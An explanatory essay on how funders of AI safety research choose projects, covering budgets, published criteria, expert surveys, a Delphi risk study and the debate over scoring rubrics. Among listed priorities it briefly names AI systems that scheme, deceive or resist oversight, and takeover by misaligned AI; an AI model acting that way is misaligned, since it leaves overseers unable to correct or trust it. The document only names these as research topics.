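# How funders of AI safety research choose among competing projects

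## What a safety research funder has to decide

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because a system pursues goals that nobody gave it or because people misuse it. Universities, non-profit organisations and companies do the research. Foundations, private donors, governments and AI developers pay for much of it, and they receive more requests than they can grant. They therefore have to compare projects that share a broad purpose but can't be measured in a common unit, such as a mathematician's theory of how machines learn and an engineer's plan to stop thieves from copying a model. Their methods range from a conversation between two colleagues to algorithms that divide a donor's money among several evaluators.

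### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, a large foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to its head (Berger, 2026). Its work on AI alone may now reach that level. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

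The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) works on a smaller scale. Evaluators called *Recommenders* advise a donor, Jaan Tallinn, and their judgments determine how parts of his budget are spent. Twelve Recommenders took part in the 2025 round, and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations. About 86% of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a rough count that sorts the 89 recipients by what their websites describe. SFF expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, including through rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

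For years, the Long-Term Future Fund focused on small grants. It has made more than 820 since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or roughly $43,000 each on average. The fund is now closing. Its managers plan to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining balance on existing applications and similar projects and pass about $0.9 million to a successor, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1 million and expects most of its grants to stay below $150,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

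Governments also fund safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, leads the Alignment Project, a coalition of public, charitable and corporate backers. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend.) The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total funding at £27 million. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised a second round for the summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

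Companies fund safety research in several ways. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's total. Thinking Machines, a developer that releases models for anyone to download, offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The safety of AI models is only one of four areas in that programme.

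These totals count different things, so adding them up would be misleading, but the differences in scale are large enough to affect how each funder decides. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, which is more than four times the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. Granting a $300,000 request would use a very small share of Coefficient Giving's budget but nearly a third of the Transformative AI Fund's starting money.

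### From budget to shortlist

A funder usually sets a budget, chooses research areas, invites proposals, screens out the ones that do not fit, scores the rest, combines the scores and allocates the money.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) illustrates the early steps. The foundation set aside roughly $40 million for five months and, after consulting technical advisors, chose 21 research areas. It starred eight favourites and warned that proposals in three others would have to meet a high standard. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Promising applicants then sent research plans, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, staff would probably need only these and a short video call to decide, but they wanted further discussion for a larger one. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full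 proposal.

A funder rules out many projects when it chooses which research areas to support, before anyone has read a proposal. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, and it did not claim that these were objectively the most important. Screening then removes most applications. The Alignment Project received more than 800, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

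Suppose that four proposals reach the same funder. All four are fictional.

- Proposal A asks for $400,000 to build tools for monitoring AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision.
- Proposal B asks for $300,000 to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, or break into a computer network.
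- Proposal C asks for $300,000 for alignment theory, mathematical work on why a trained system behaves as it does and when people could trust it in new situations.
- Proposal D asks for $200,000 to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's oversight.

Projects A, B, C and D cost $1.2 million together. A funder with $600,000 could pay for A and D, or for B and C, but not for A and B.

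Which of these projects would be seriously considered depends on the call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's 21 areas included monitoring a model's internal activity, which is close to A. They also included some theory, so C might have qualified, though wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems were among the three areas with a high bar. Capability evaluations had a separate call. Protecting model weights was not on the list, and although the foundation expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas, it gave priority to work within them. D would have fit better in the Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* for AI security technologies, which awards between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year.

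### From scores to money

Evaluators score a proposal on *criteria*, which are qualities such as the strength of the team. Two other very common criteria are importance and tractability. *Importance* is how much harm the research would avert if it succeeded and people used the results. *Tractability* is how much progress a stated sum of money would buy in a stated time. A project can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a complete theory of alignment would be enormously important, but $300,000 might buy almost no progress towards it.

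A *weight* is a number that sets how much a criterion or reviewer counts in the total. (It is unrelated to the model weights in proposal D.) An *aggregation rule* turns many scores or votes into one ranking or allocation. For example, one rule averages the scores and another counts how many reviewers put each project first, and the two can pick different winners.

Some funders never write scores down. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. One person may then do the scoring mentally, and the rule for combining scores may simply be that a second person agrees. That is still a rule, though outsiders will find it hard to inspect.

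A funder then has to set a *funding threshold*, or bar, the score below which it rejects a proposal. Whether a proposal clears the bar depends on the budget and the competition as much as on the proposal itself. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to leave room for its most important bets.

A funder also has to decide how much to give a proposal that is above the bar. *Marginal value* is the good done by the next dollar given to a project, and it usually falls as the project receives more. The first $100,000 for proposal A might pay for a working prototype, and the last $100,000 for a nicer interface.

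*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it, including what other funders would have paid for. Britain's AI Security Institute makes it a condition of its *AISI Challenge Fund*, which is for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". OpenAI said that its gift to the Alignment Project did not alter the selection process and only raised the number of already vetted projects that the programme could afford. The gift therefore paid for the projects next in line. If the ranking was sound, these were weaker than the average winner, so the impact of the $7.5 million should be judged by these additional projects rather than by the average winner.

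Finally, a *portfolio* is the whole set of projects a funder supports, which it can judge together instead of one at a time. A funder may choose B and C because each looks better than D, and then have nobody working on theft.

### Why these projects are hard to rank

Funders of AI safety research mostly can't count results the way a health charity counts infections before and after it acts, because the events they care about most are rare or have never happened. If nobody steals a model that a project was meant to protect, perhaps nobody would have stolen it anyway. Open Philanthropy points out that an AI system might behave very badly only in situations that are rare before release, hard to find by searching, and common afterwards. In that case, a series of tests without incident is weak evidence that a safety technique works.

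Funders can probably learn little from their own past grants about how to choose projects. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. If one grant in a hundred were such a success, the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants over nine years would have produced about eight. Eight cases are too few to show which way of choosing works best, and a funder can infer very little from a failed grant about whether it chose badly.

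Much of the benefit also depends on future conditions that nobody can specify. Open Philanthropy thinks that many techniques for making the first near-human systems safe will probably break down on far more capable ones. If so, proposal A might matter a great deal but only for three years, while C might be worthless until then and essential later. How a funder ranks them depends on when it expects powerful AI to arrive. Coefficient Giving has not settled on one date. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while others hedge across different dates.

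Evaluators also disagree about the danger. Open Philanthropy was about to spend $40 million on the problem when it called the reasons to expect AI systems with harmful goals of their own plausible but not conclusive. Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving technical alignment. He now calls that one part of the problem, and his foundation's programme also covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. A funder who holds the older view has more reason to pay for C, while one who holds the newer view has more reason to look at B and D.

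Evaluators can recommend very different amounts for the same organisation, as they did in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The round had a main group of six Recommenders and two groups of three, one concerned with freedom and one with fairness. For Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research organisation, the main group recommended $12,000, the freedom group $1,002,000 and the fairness group nothing. Some of that gap may not be disagreement, since a group has less reason to fund a project if it expects another group to cover the project's needs, but this probably doesn't explain all of the roughly eightyfold difference between the main and freedom groups.

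Some safety research can also do harm. Thinking Machines notes that the cyber skills a model uses to find and repair weaknesses in software can also help attackers exploit them. It proposes training a model towards defensive skills and then measuring how much attackers and defenders each gain. Proposal B carries a version of this risk, because a careless developer could train a model to pass a good test of a dangerous skill. A scoring system whose lowest score is zero can't show that a project would do more harm than good.

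### Three families of method

Funders have responded to these difficulties in three broad ways. Some use formal criteria, such as a weighted scoring sheet or an estimate of value per dollar, to break a judgment into parts. They assume they can name in advance what makes a project good and how much each part matters. Others collect judgments from many experts or stakeholders through surveys, review panels or votes. They assume that these people know something relevant and that their errors are not all in the same direction. A third group uses hybrids, which put human judgments through a formal structure. These funders assume they can tell which evaluators or rules to trust, even when they cannot tell which projects to trust.

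Large public programmes tend to combine selection methods. The Alignment Project used stated criteria to make its shortlist, then relied on expert reviewers and a board. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a different combination, in which Recommenders estimate marginal value and an algorithm turns the estimates into funding amounts.

The methods also differ in how long they take. A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund lasts six to eight months, while Coefficient Giving approved $10 million towards a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its impact. If that is right, a method that reaches roughly the same answers in half the time is a large improvement. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager doubts that evaluators' hours are the largest bottleneck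 and puts more emphasis on noticing important considerations that others underrate. On that view, speed matters less than whether a strange but promising proposal can score well enough to be funded.

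## Ranking research areas by asking experts

Some funders choose their research areas in private, as Open Philanthropy did with its list of 21. Other organisations have asked dozens or hundreds of experts and published the answers. Some surveys asked which research would help most, while others asked which risks are worst or which fields deserve more money. An expert can give a different answer to each question without contradicting themselves.

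### The IAPS survey

In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a numerical ranking of technical safety research. *Expert Survey* divides the field into 105 areas under 20 broader categories and doesn't cover governance or policy. The researchers took most of the list from recent literature on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, then revised it after talking to about 15 specialists.

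The survey went to 515 researchers, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and then saw the areas inside them, usually three to seven, each with a short description. Respondents rated two statements about each area on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and they could answer "don't know" or skip an area.

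The importance statement was that solving an area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

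O'Brien and colleagues then averaged the ratings and multiplied the two means to get a score out of 25, which they called *promise*. Multiplying favors areas that rate well on both measures. For example, means of 5 and 2 give a score of 10, while two means of 3.5 give 12.25, although both pairs add up to 7.

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, regardless of score, which left 76. This excluded every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research.

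The ten areas with the highest promise were as follows.

| Rank | Research area | Promise | Mean importance | Mean tractability | Ratings of importance and of tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | 20.22 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 and 3 |
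| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 and 9 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 and 4 |
| 6 | Detecting latent or unmeasured capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 and 16 |
| 7 | Metrics and evaluations for multi-agent systems | 18.35 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 and 7 |
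| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 18.29 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 7 and 6 |
| 9 | Measuring cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 18.06 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4 and 4 |
| 10 | Handling conflicts between values | 18.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4 and 4 |

The top-ranked area in IAPS's *Expert Survey* is forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. Most of the others involve testing or monitoring models. The survey's online summary therefore advises anyone with less than $10 million and two years to fund dangerous-capability evaluations, oversight tools and work on systems of many interacting agents.

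Respondents thought some other areas were just as important but much harder to make progress on. Access control and interface hardening, which limits who and what can reach a model's weights, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Supply chain integrity scored 4.57 and 3.00, and weight security and key management scored 4.50 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need coordinated programmes of more than $10 million over two to five years. A low tractability score in this survey means experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much, so low scores should concern the Transformative AI Fund, with its $1 million, more than Coefficient Giving.

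The four invented proposals rank far apart. Proposal A (monitoring agents) is in the fourth-ranked area. Proposal B (dangerous-capability evaluations) is in the second or fifth, depending on the danger it tests for. Proposal D (protecting model weights) is in weight security, which ranked 31st with a score of 14.63. Proposal C (alignment theory) is harder to place. It would rank 54th as formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets a specification, or 68th as the theory of deep learning. A funder who followed the ranking strictly would write a call for proposals that covered A and B but not C.

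That would be a strange way to treat D, whose proposed budget is $200,000, a fiftieth of the $10 million in the survey question. Even if $10 million would make little difference to weight security as a whole, the area could still contain a $200,000 project well worth doing.

### How firm the order is

Six of the top ten areas rest on three or four ratings of importance. The *standard error* of a mean shows how much this matters. It estimates how far the mean would typically move if someone put the same question to a different group of similar experts:

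standard error = standard deviation ÷ √n

The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their mean, and n is the number of ratings. With a standard deviation of 1, four ratings give a standard error of 0.5, and sixteen give 0.25.

The top-ranked area received four whole-number ratings of tractability, which averaged 4.25. The standard error would be 0.25 if the ratings were 4, 4, 4 and 5, the closest agreement possible with that average, and 0.48 if they were 3, 4, 5 and 5. All three ratings of importance were 5, which gives a standard error of zero, but three people are too few to show how much other experts would disagree.

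At least one person rated the top-ranked area's tractability but not its importance. If that person had rated its importance at 4, its mean importance rating would have been 4.75 and its promise score 20.19, and CBRN evaluations would have ranked first. A neutral 3 would have dropped it into a tie for fourth.

Agent oversight, in fourth place, had nine ratings on each question and unusually close agreement among them. Even so, its promise score of 19.70 has a standard error of about 1.4, assuming that the errors in the two means are independent. The range within one standard error, roughly 18.3 to 21.1, includes the scores of every area from second place to eighth. A funder therefore shouldn't prefer B to A just because CBRN evaluations ranked two places above agent oversight.

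Four areas of evaluation research had 14 to 16 ratings each and scored from 15.45 to 18.59. Six areas of theory, including formal verification and decision theory, had 10 to 12 ratings each and scored from 8.04 to 13.06. The order within each group could fairly easily be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups.

Differences in scores between categories might partly reflect who did the rating. Respondents rated only the categories they chose, so the people who scored evaluations were mostly different from those who scored security. O'Brien and colleagues also recruited mainly by inviting people who had written papers that exemplified each area, so many respondents were probably rating their own field. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether they were. Enthusiasm for one's own work can't fully explain the differences, since the people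 who chose the theory category gave its areas middling scores, but some groups may be stricter than others.

Differences in how strictly experts rate could greatly change an area's rank. Weight security and cyber evaluations had the same mean importance, 4.50, but weight security scored 3.25 for tractability and ranked 31st, while cyber evaluations scored 4.25 and ranked fifth. If the four experts who rated weight security were one point stricter about tractability than the four who rated cyber evaluations, that alone would explain the gap in rank. There is no evidence that they were. O'Brien and colleagues could have tested for this by asking all the experts to rate a few of the same areas.

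The published shortlist also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues write that their table of the 15 most promising areas includes only those with a mean of at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 score lower on tractability. Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions has a mean of 3.86, and mechanistic understanding of LLM reasoning has 3.50. According to the full results, exactly 15 areas pass the filter, but the table lists the 15 with the highest promise scores, so the filter was probably never applied. A corrected table would replace these two with pluralistic value alignment and an area on transparency and communication between agents. The top ten would stay the same.

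Experts disagreed most about building verifiable and robust AI architectures, meaning systems designed from the start so that people can prove things about them. The tractability ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7, which is very large on a five-point scale, so few of the twelve experts gave a rating close to the mean of 3.33. Feature and circuit analysis, which takes a network apart to find out what its pieces do, had the next most disagreement, followed by datacenter security. Before rejecting an area with such divided ratings, a funder might reasonably ask the experts at both extremes for their reasons. Experts agreed most about detecting latent capabilities, which are abilities that a model has but does not show in tests. This area came sixth, but with 16 ratings and little spread, it is arguably the best-supported entry in the top ten.

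O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call the results directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. They suspect that the large share of machine learning academics among respondents skewed the results towards topics popular in that field. They also accept that framing the question around two years and $10 million disadvantages research that needs more time or money. Finally, they report that respondents named 16 research directions missing from the list.

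The wording of the questions also causes problems. The importance statement assumes that researchers solve an area's core challenges, while the tractability statement requires only measurable progress. An area can therefore score highly on both even if $10 million would buy measurable progress towards a solution that nobody ever reaches. The scale also records how strongly an expert agrees, not how much harm the research would avert. Two experts might both tick "strongly agree" when one is certain that a technique would prevent accidents killing 100 people and the other is certain that it would prevent a pandemic.

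The claim that dangerous-capability evaluations are short of money is less well supported than the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask how much funding each area already had. They cite free-text remarks by five of the 31 respondents who favoured this work. These five saw a lack of money for top talent as the main bottleneck. Their answers also predate most of the recent growth in Coefficient Giving's spending.

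### Priorities without scores

A government can also invite experts to agree on a document, as Singapore has done twice. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The drafters started from existing research agendas from companies, governments and academics, and revised the text over several rounds of comments until it contained what they considered points of broad consensus. O'Brien and colleagues note that overviews of this kind describe research directions without trying to rank them.

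The second version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, followed a meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann (2026), two of its three lead writers, narrow the choice somewhat in the executive summary, which identifies three priorities as critical after the past year's developments: preventing misuse and making society more resilient to it; the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter; and evaluating and controlling AI systems that resist oversight.

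They also list the research that experts judge most urgent in seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to child safety. The list has about 35 research directions, which are not scored or ranked. A funder with $600,000 could use it to support funding either A or B, but not to choose between them.

The lists probably stay long because adding a topic is easy and pleases whoever works on it, while removing one means telling a colleague that it matters less. The 2025 drafters said they had tried to be inclusive of suggested research topics. The document is therefore fairly useful for finding gaps in a call for proposals, but much less useful for deciding what to leave out.

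Casper and Mindermann put methods for durably removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models among the urgent priorities for both biological security and open-weight safety. But in the IAPS survey, the area that included this kind of "unlearning" ranked 67th of 76, based on four ratings of importance and five of tractability. A few sceptical respondents could explain the low rank. The survey's date could also explain it, because open-weight models have since become much more capable, as could its question, because an urgent problem may be one that $10 million can't do much about. A funder considering unlearning projects would need to know which explanation is right, but can't tell from either document.

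### Ranking risks with a Delphi panel

In a *Delphi* study, a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. After each round, the organisers show everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and panellists may revise their answers. This is meant to keep people from deferring to the most senior member, and to use the shared reasons to clear up disagreements that come only from misreading a definition.

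*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts rated up to 24 kinds of AI risk and could explain their ratings. In October they saw charts of the first-round answers and the anonymous comments, and in November they repeated the process. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

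To rate severity, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If an expert gave the levels 10, 15, 25, 30 and 20 points, the expected severity would be 0.10 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.35. This format records how uncertain an expert is, which a single rating from 1 to 5 would not.

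Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk in the study, far more than rated each item in the IAPS survey, so sampling error is smaller. The highest-rated risks are still nearly tied. In the scenario with no new efforts to reduce the risks, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other), and weapons and cyberattacks all averaged 3.49. Power centralisation averaged 3.47 and false information 3.44.

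The ranking also depends on which summary of the answers a funder uses. Competitive dynamics ties for first on average severity, but the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, below power centralisation (18.0%) and dangerous capabilities (21.5%). These estimates are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation.

As in the IAPS survey, experts rated only the risks they knew about. As a check, Saeri and colleagues also asked every panellist to pick three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or care about things that the severity scale missed.

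Extra rounds can't fix a problem that the whole panel shares. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Panellists who converge after reading each other's reasons may have corrected mistakes or drifted towards the majority, and the final numbers would look the same either way.

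The main difficulty for a funder, though, is that research on a severe risk is not necessarily a good investment. Racing between developers may be as dangerous as the panel believes, yet a laboratory project may do almost nothing to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk is. Proposals B and D could both claim to reduce the danger from weapons and cyberattacks, B by finding out what a model can do and D by preventing its theft. The severity score gives a funder no reason to prefer either.

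Panellists in the study also rated each risk on the assumption that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against it. Their estimated chance of catastrophe then fell by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics, to 7%, and by a similar amount for dangerous capabilities, to 12%. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that these risks are the most tractable, because a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. They also described those efforts only briefly, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies, most of which need not have involved research.

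### Asking leaders where the money should go

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) asked attendees whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various problems "on the current margin". This is closer to the question a funder faces. Attendees answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and 59 allowed the organisers to publish their answers.

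Support was strongest for work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more spent on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the traditional concern of alignment research, averaged −0.14. The negative score came almost entirely from respondents who thought AI that could do over 90% of today's jobs would probably arrive after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more.

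Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14, while advocacy and policy were near the top. This doesn't contradict the IAPS survey, whose respondents compared technical areas only with each other and not with policy. Some of the leaders also said they had favoured the fields that seemed most neglected, so the low vote for technical research may partly reflect how much money it already receives.

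One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already thought alike, then given them a reading list that included widely read memos arguing for more work on human takeover. The critic thought that polling them afterwards and reporting that leaders agreed would mostly amplify the opinions of a few prominent people, and guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. The critic also found the question ambiguous, because respondents could assume either a fixed budget, where they must vote some areas down to vote others up, or a growing one, where they can vote for everything. The survey averages both kinds of answer together.

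An organiser conceded that the group leaned towards one set of views and that some people had answered after reading the memos. But the organisers highlighted particular memos only at the start and soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos urging more work on risks, such as human takeover, from AI that obeys its operators received many votes, while some of the highlighted memos received fewer. The organiser lacked full data but thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

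The reply makes it less likely that the reading list produced the result, since attendees who upvoted those memos may well have agreed with them already. It does little to rule out that the choice of guests produced it. The organisers could test the effect of the memos by comparing people who answered before the memos circulated with people who answered after, but they would need a different guest list to find out whether the rest of the field agrees.

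## Scoring proposals against weighted criteria

Once a funder has chosen its research areas, a common way to compare proposals within them is to score each one on several criteria and combine the scores using weights. Most AI safety funders publish their criteria. Weights are much harder to find, and critics have argued that some of the largest funders don't use any.

### What funders say they look for

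Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* lists four criteria. Relevance is how directly a proposal addresses important problems in model safety. Feasibility is how likely the project is to succeed with its plan, resources and team. Construct validity, which applies only to evaluations, is how well a test captures the capability it is meant to measure. Simplicity and generality cover how easily others could implement, reproduce and reuse the work.

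The Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) lists five criteria. Four are how much a project could reduce existential risk, whether it can make meaningful progress in the short time before AI becomes as capable as people, how well it fits the programme's focus areas, and whether the team can carry it out. The fifth favours risky projects that could have a very large effect.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, gives the fullest descriptions of criteria. The five criteria are relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (clear outputs and a route to using them), and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. Each has three or four requirements. For example, an innovative proposal has to go beyond incremental improvements to existing work. Proposals are shortlisted on these criteria. A panel then assesses the full applications,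 and each funder in the coalition may score them by its own criteria.

Open Philanthropy did not list criteria in its 2025 call for technical research, but it marked its favourite topics with stars and its high-bar topics with daggers, which worked as a rough weight on subject matter. For AI governance grants, it published six considerations: the applicant's theory of change (how the work would lead to the intended result), track record, strategic judgment, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. It said it would judge these holistically.

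| Funder | What it publishes | Detail on each item | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Four criteria | One question | None |
| Foresight Institute | Five criteria | A short description | None |
| AI Security Institute (Alignment Project) | Five criteria | Three or four requirements | None |
| Open Philanthropy (technical call) | 21 research areas | A guide to each area | None, apart from stars and daggers |

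None of these funders describes what earns a 3 instead of a 4. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), which tests language models as grant reviewers, describes the scores on its scale from 1 to 6. A proposal gets a 5 if it meets most of the criteria to an excellent level and has only very minor weaknesses, and a 2 if it meets some of them adequately but has significant weaknesses. The reviewer still has to decide privately how much each criterion counts. By contrast, *Annex C* of a British government research call outside AI, updated in January 2024, gives each criterion a percentage weight. Assessors are also asked to justify their scores in writing.

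Applicants notice when a funder doesn't publish the weights for its criteria. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) includes a question that published weights would have answered, about which of the five criteria tends to be most decisive for the shortlist.

The choice of criteria can matter more than the scores. Proposal C, on alignment theory, could score well on the institute's innovation criterion but might struggle to show a clear route to practical use. The Foresight Institute would probably reject it before scoring, because its programme excludes general alignment research. Proposal B, on dangerous-capability evaluations, is the only one of the four that Thinking Machines would clearly judge on construct validity.

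Reviewers may also use unpublished criteria, so a funder's published list may differ from what they actually consider. *Criteria for assessing grant applications* (2019), a systematic review, found only 12 empirical studies of the criteria reviewers apply. None focused on interdisciplinary research, though much AI safety work is interdisciplinary. Some of the criteria reviewers used conflicted with the ideal of impartiality.

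### The dispute over rubrics

In June 2025 the head of an AI policy advocacy group accused the field's five largest institutional funders of judging grants by an informal and subjective method. The five were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. All of them had turned his group down, so he was not a neutral source, but he could quote their rejections. In its final email, Open Philanthropy wrote that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear an especially high bar, and expressed doubts about the group's political skills. It gave no scores and did not say how high the bar was. He could connect the email to at most three of the foundation's six published considerations.

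He compared this with public funding for homelessness services, where he had run grant competitions for five years. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance, and up to 2 for helping them increase their income. Independent judges rated qualities that could not be counted, and the organisers published the final scores. He wanted AI safety funders to adopt similar *rubrics*, which state the criteria, the points available for each, and what a proposal must do to earn them.

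He argued mainly that rubrics protect funders from their own biases. To give a project a high score just because they like it, evaluators would have to claim that it meets written requirements when it does not. He would let a funder overrule the totals if it wrote down its reasons. He also thought that funders could easily afford the work, because about half a percent of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI governance grants would pay for a couple of full-time staff to design rubrics.

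The comparison with housing is only partly convincing. Anyone can count apartments, but the nearest equivalents he suggested for AI grants were meetings, papers, videos or laws per dollar. A funder could count the papers that came out of proposal C without learning whether the theory in them was any good. Written weights can also be wrong. He criticised one foundation for giving five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for showing that a project was needed. He said he could criticise those weights only because the foundation had published them. That is a good argument for transparency, but it doesn't show that the foundation made better grants.

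He sent the five funders a draft before publishing it. Several people offered corrections, but he wrote that none affected his main point. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that of course the fund had no formal criteria, and doubted that any functional fund did. That goes too far, since the British call gave its criteria percentage weights. The manager added that the fund deliberately used evaluators with different principles. Another manager at the same fund said that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative best guesses.

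At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Others could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold, which was historically between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. A critic rightly objected that a single number records a judgment without explaining it. But the scale has one advantage over most rubrics, since evaluators can give negative scores to projects they think would do harm.

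Macroscopic Ventures has since partnered on a call for proposals worth about $10 million, which the Astralis Foundation published as *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026). The call describes what the funders look for in applicants and applications, so these applicants at least have some guidance before they write.

### The case for judgment

In a 2016 essay on what it called *hits-based giving*, Open Philanthropy had defended a more personal way of choosing grants. It suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does, and it was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. A $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

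A simple rubric can easily undervalue a risky grant with a large potential payoff. Suppose a funder scores impact and likelihood of success from 1 to 5, and the risky grant would save ten times as many lives as the safe one if it worked. If the safe grant gets a 4 for impact, the risky one can get at most a 5. If they then get 5 and 1 for likelihood of success, the safe grant wins by 9 to 6. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them widens the gap to 20 to 5. The Foresight Institute tries to correct for this by rewarding high-risk projects directly. This is slightly odd, because a low chance of success can lose a project points for feasibility and help it earn points for risk.

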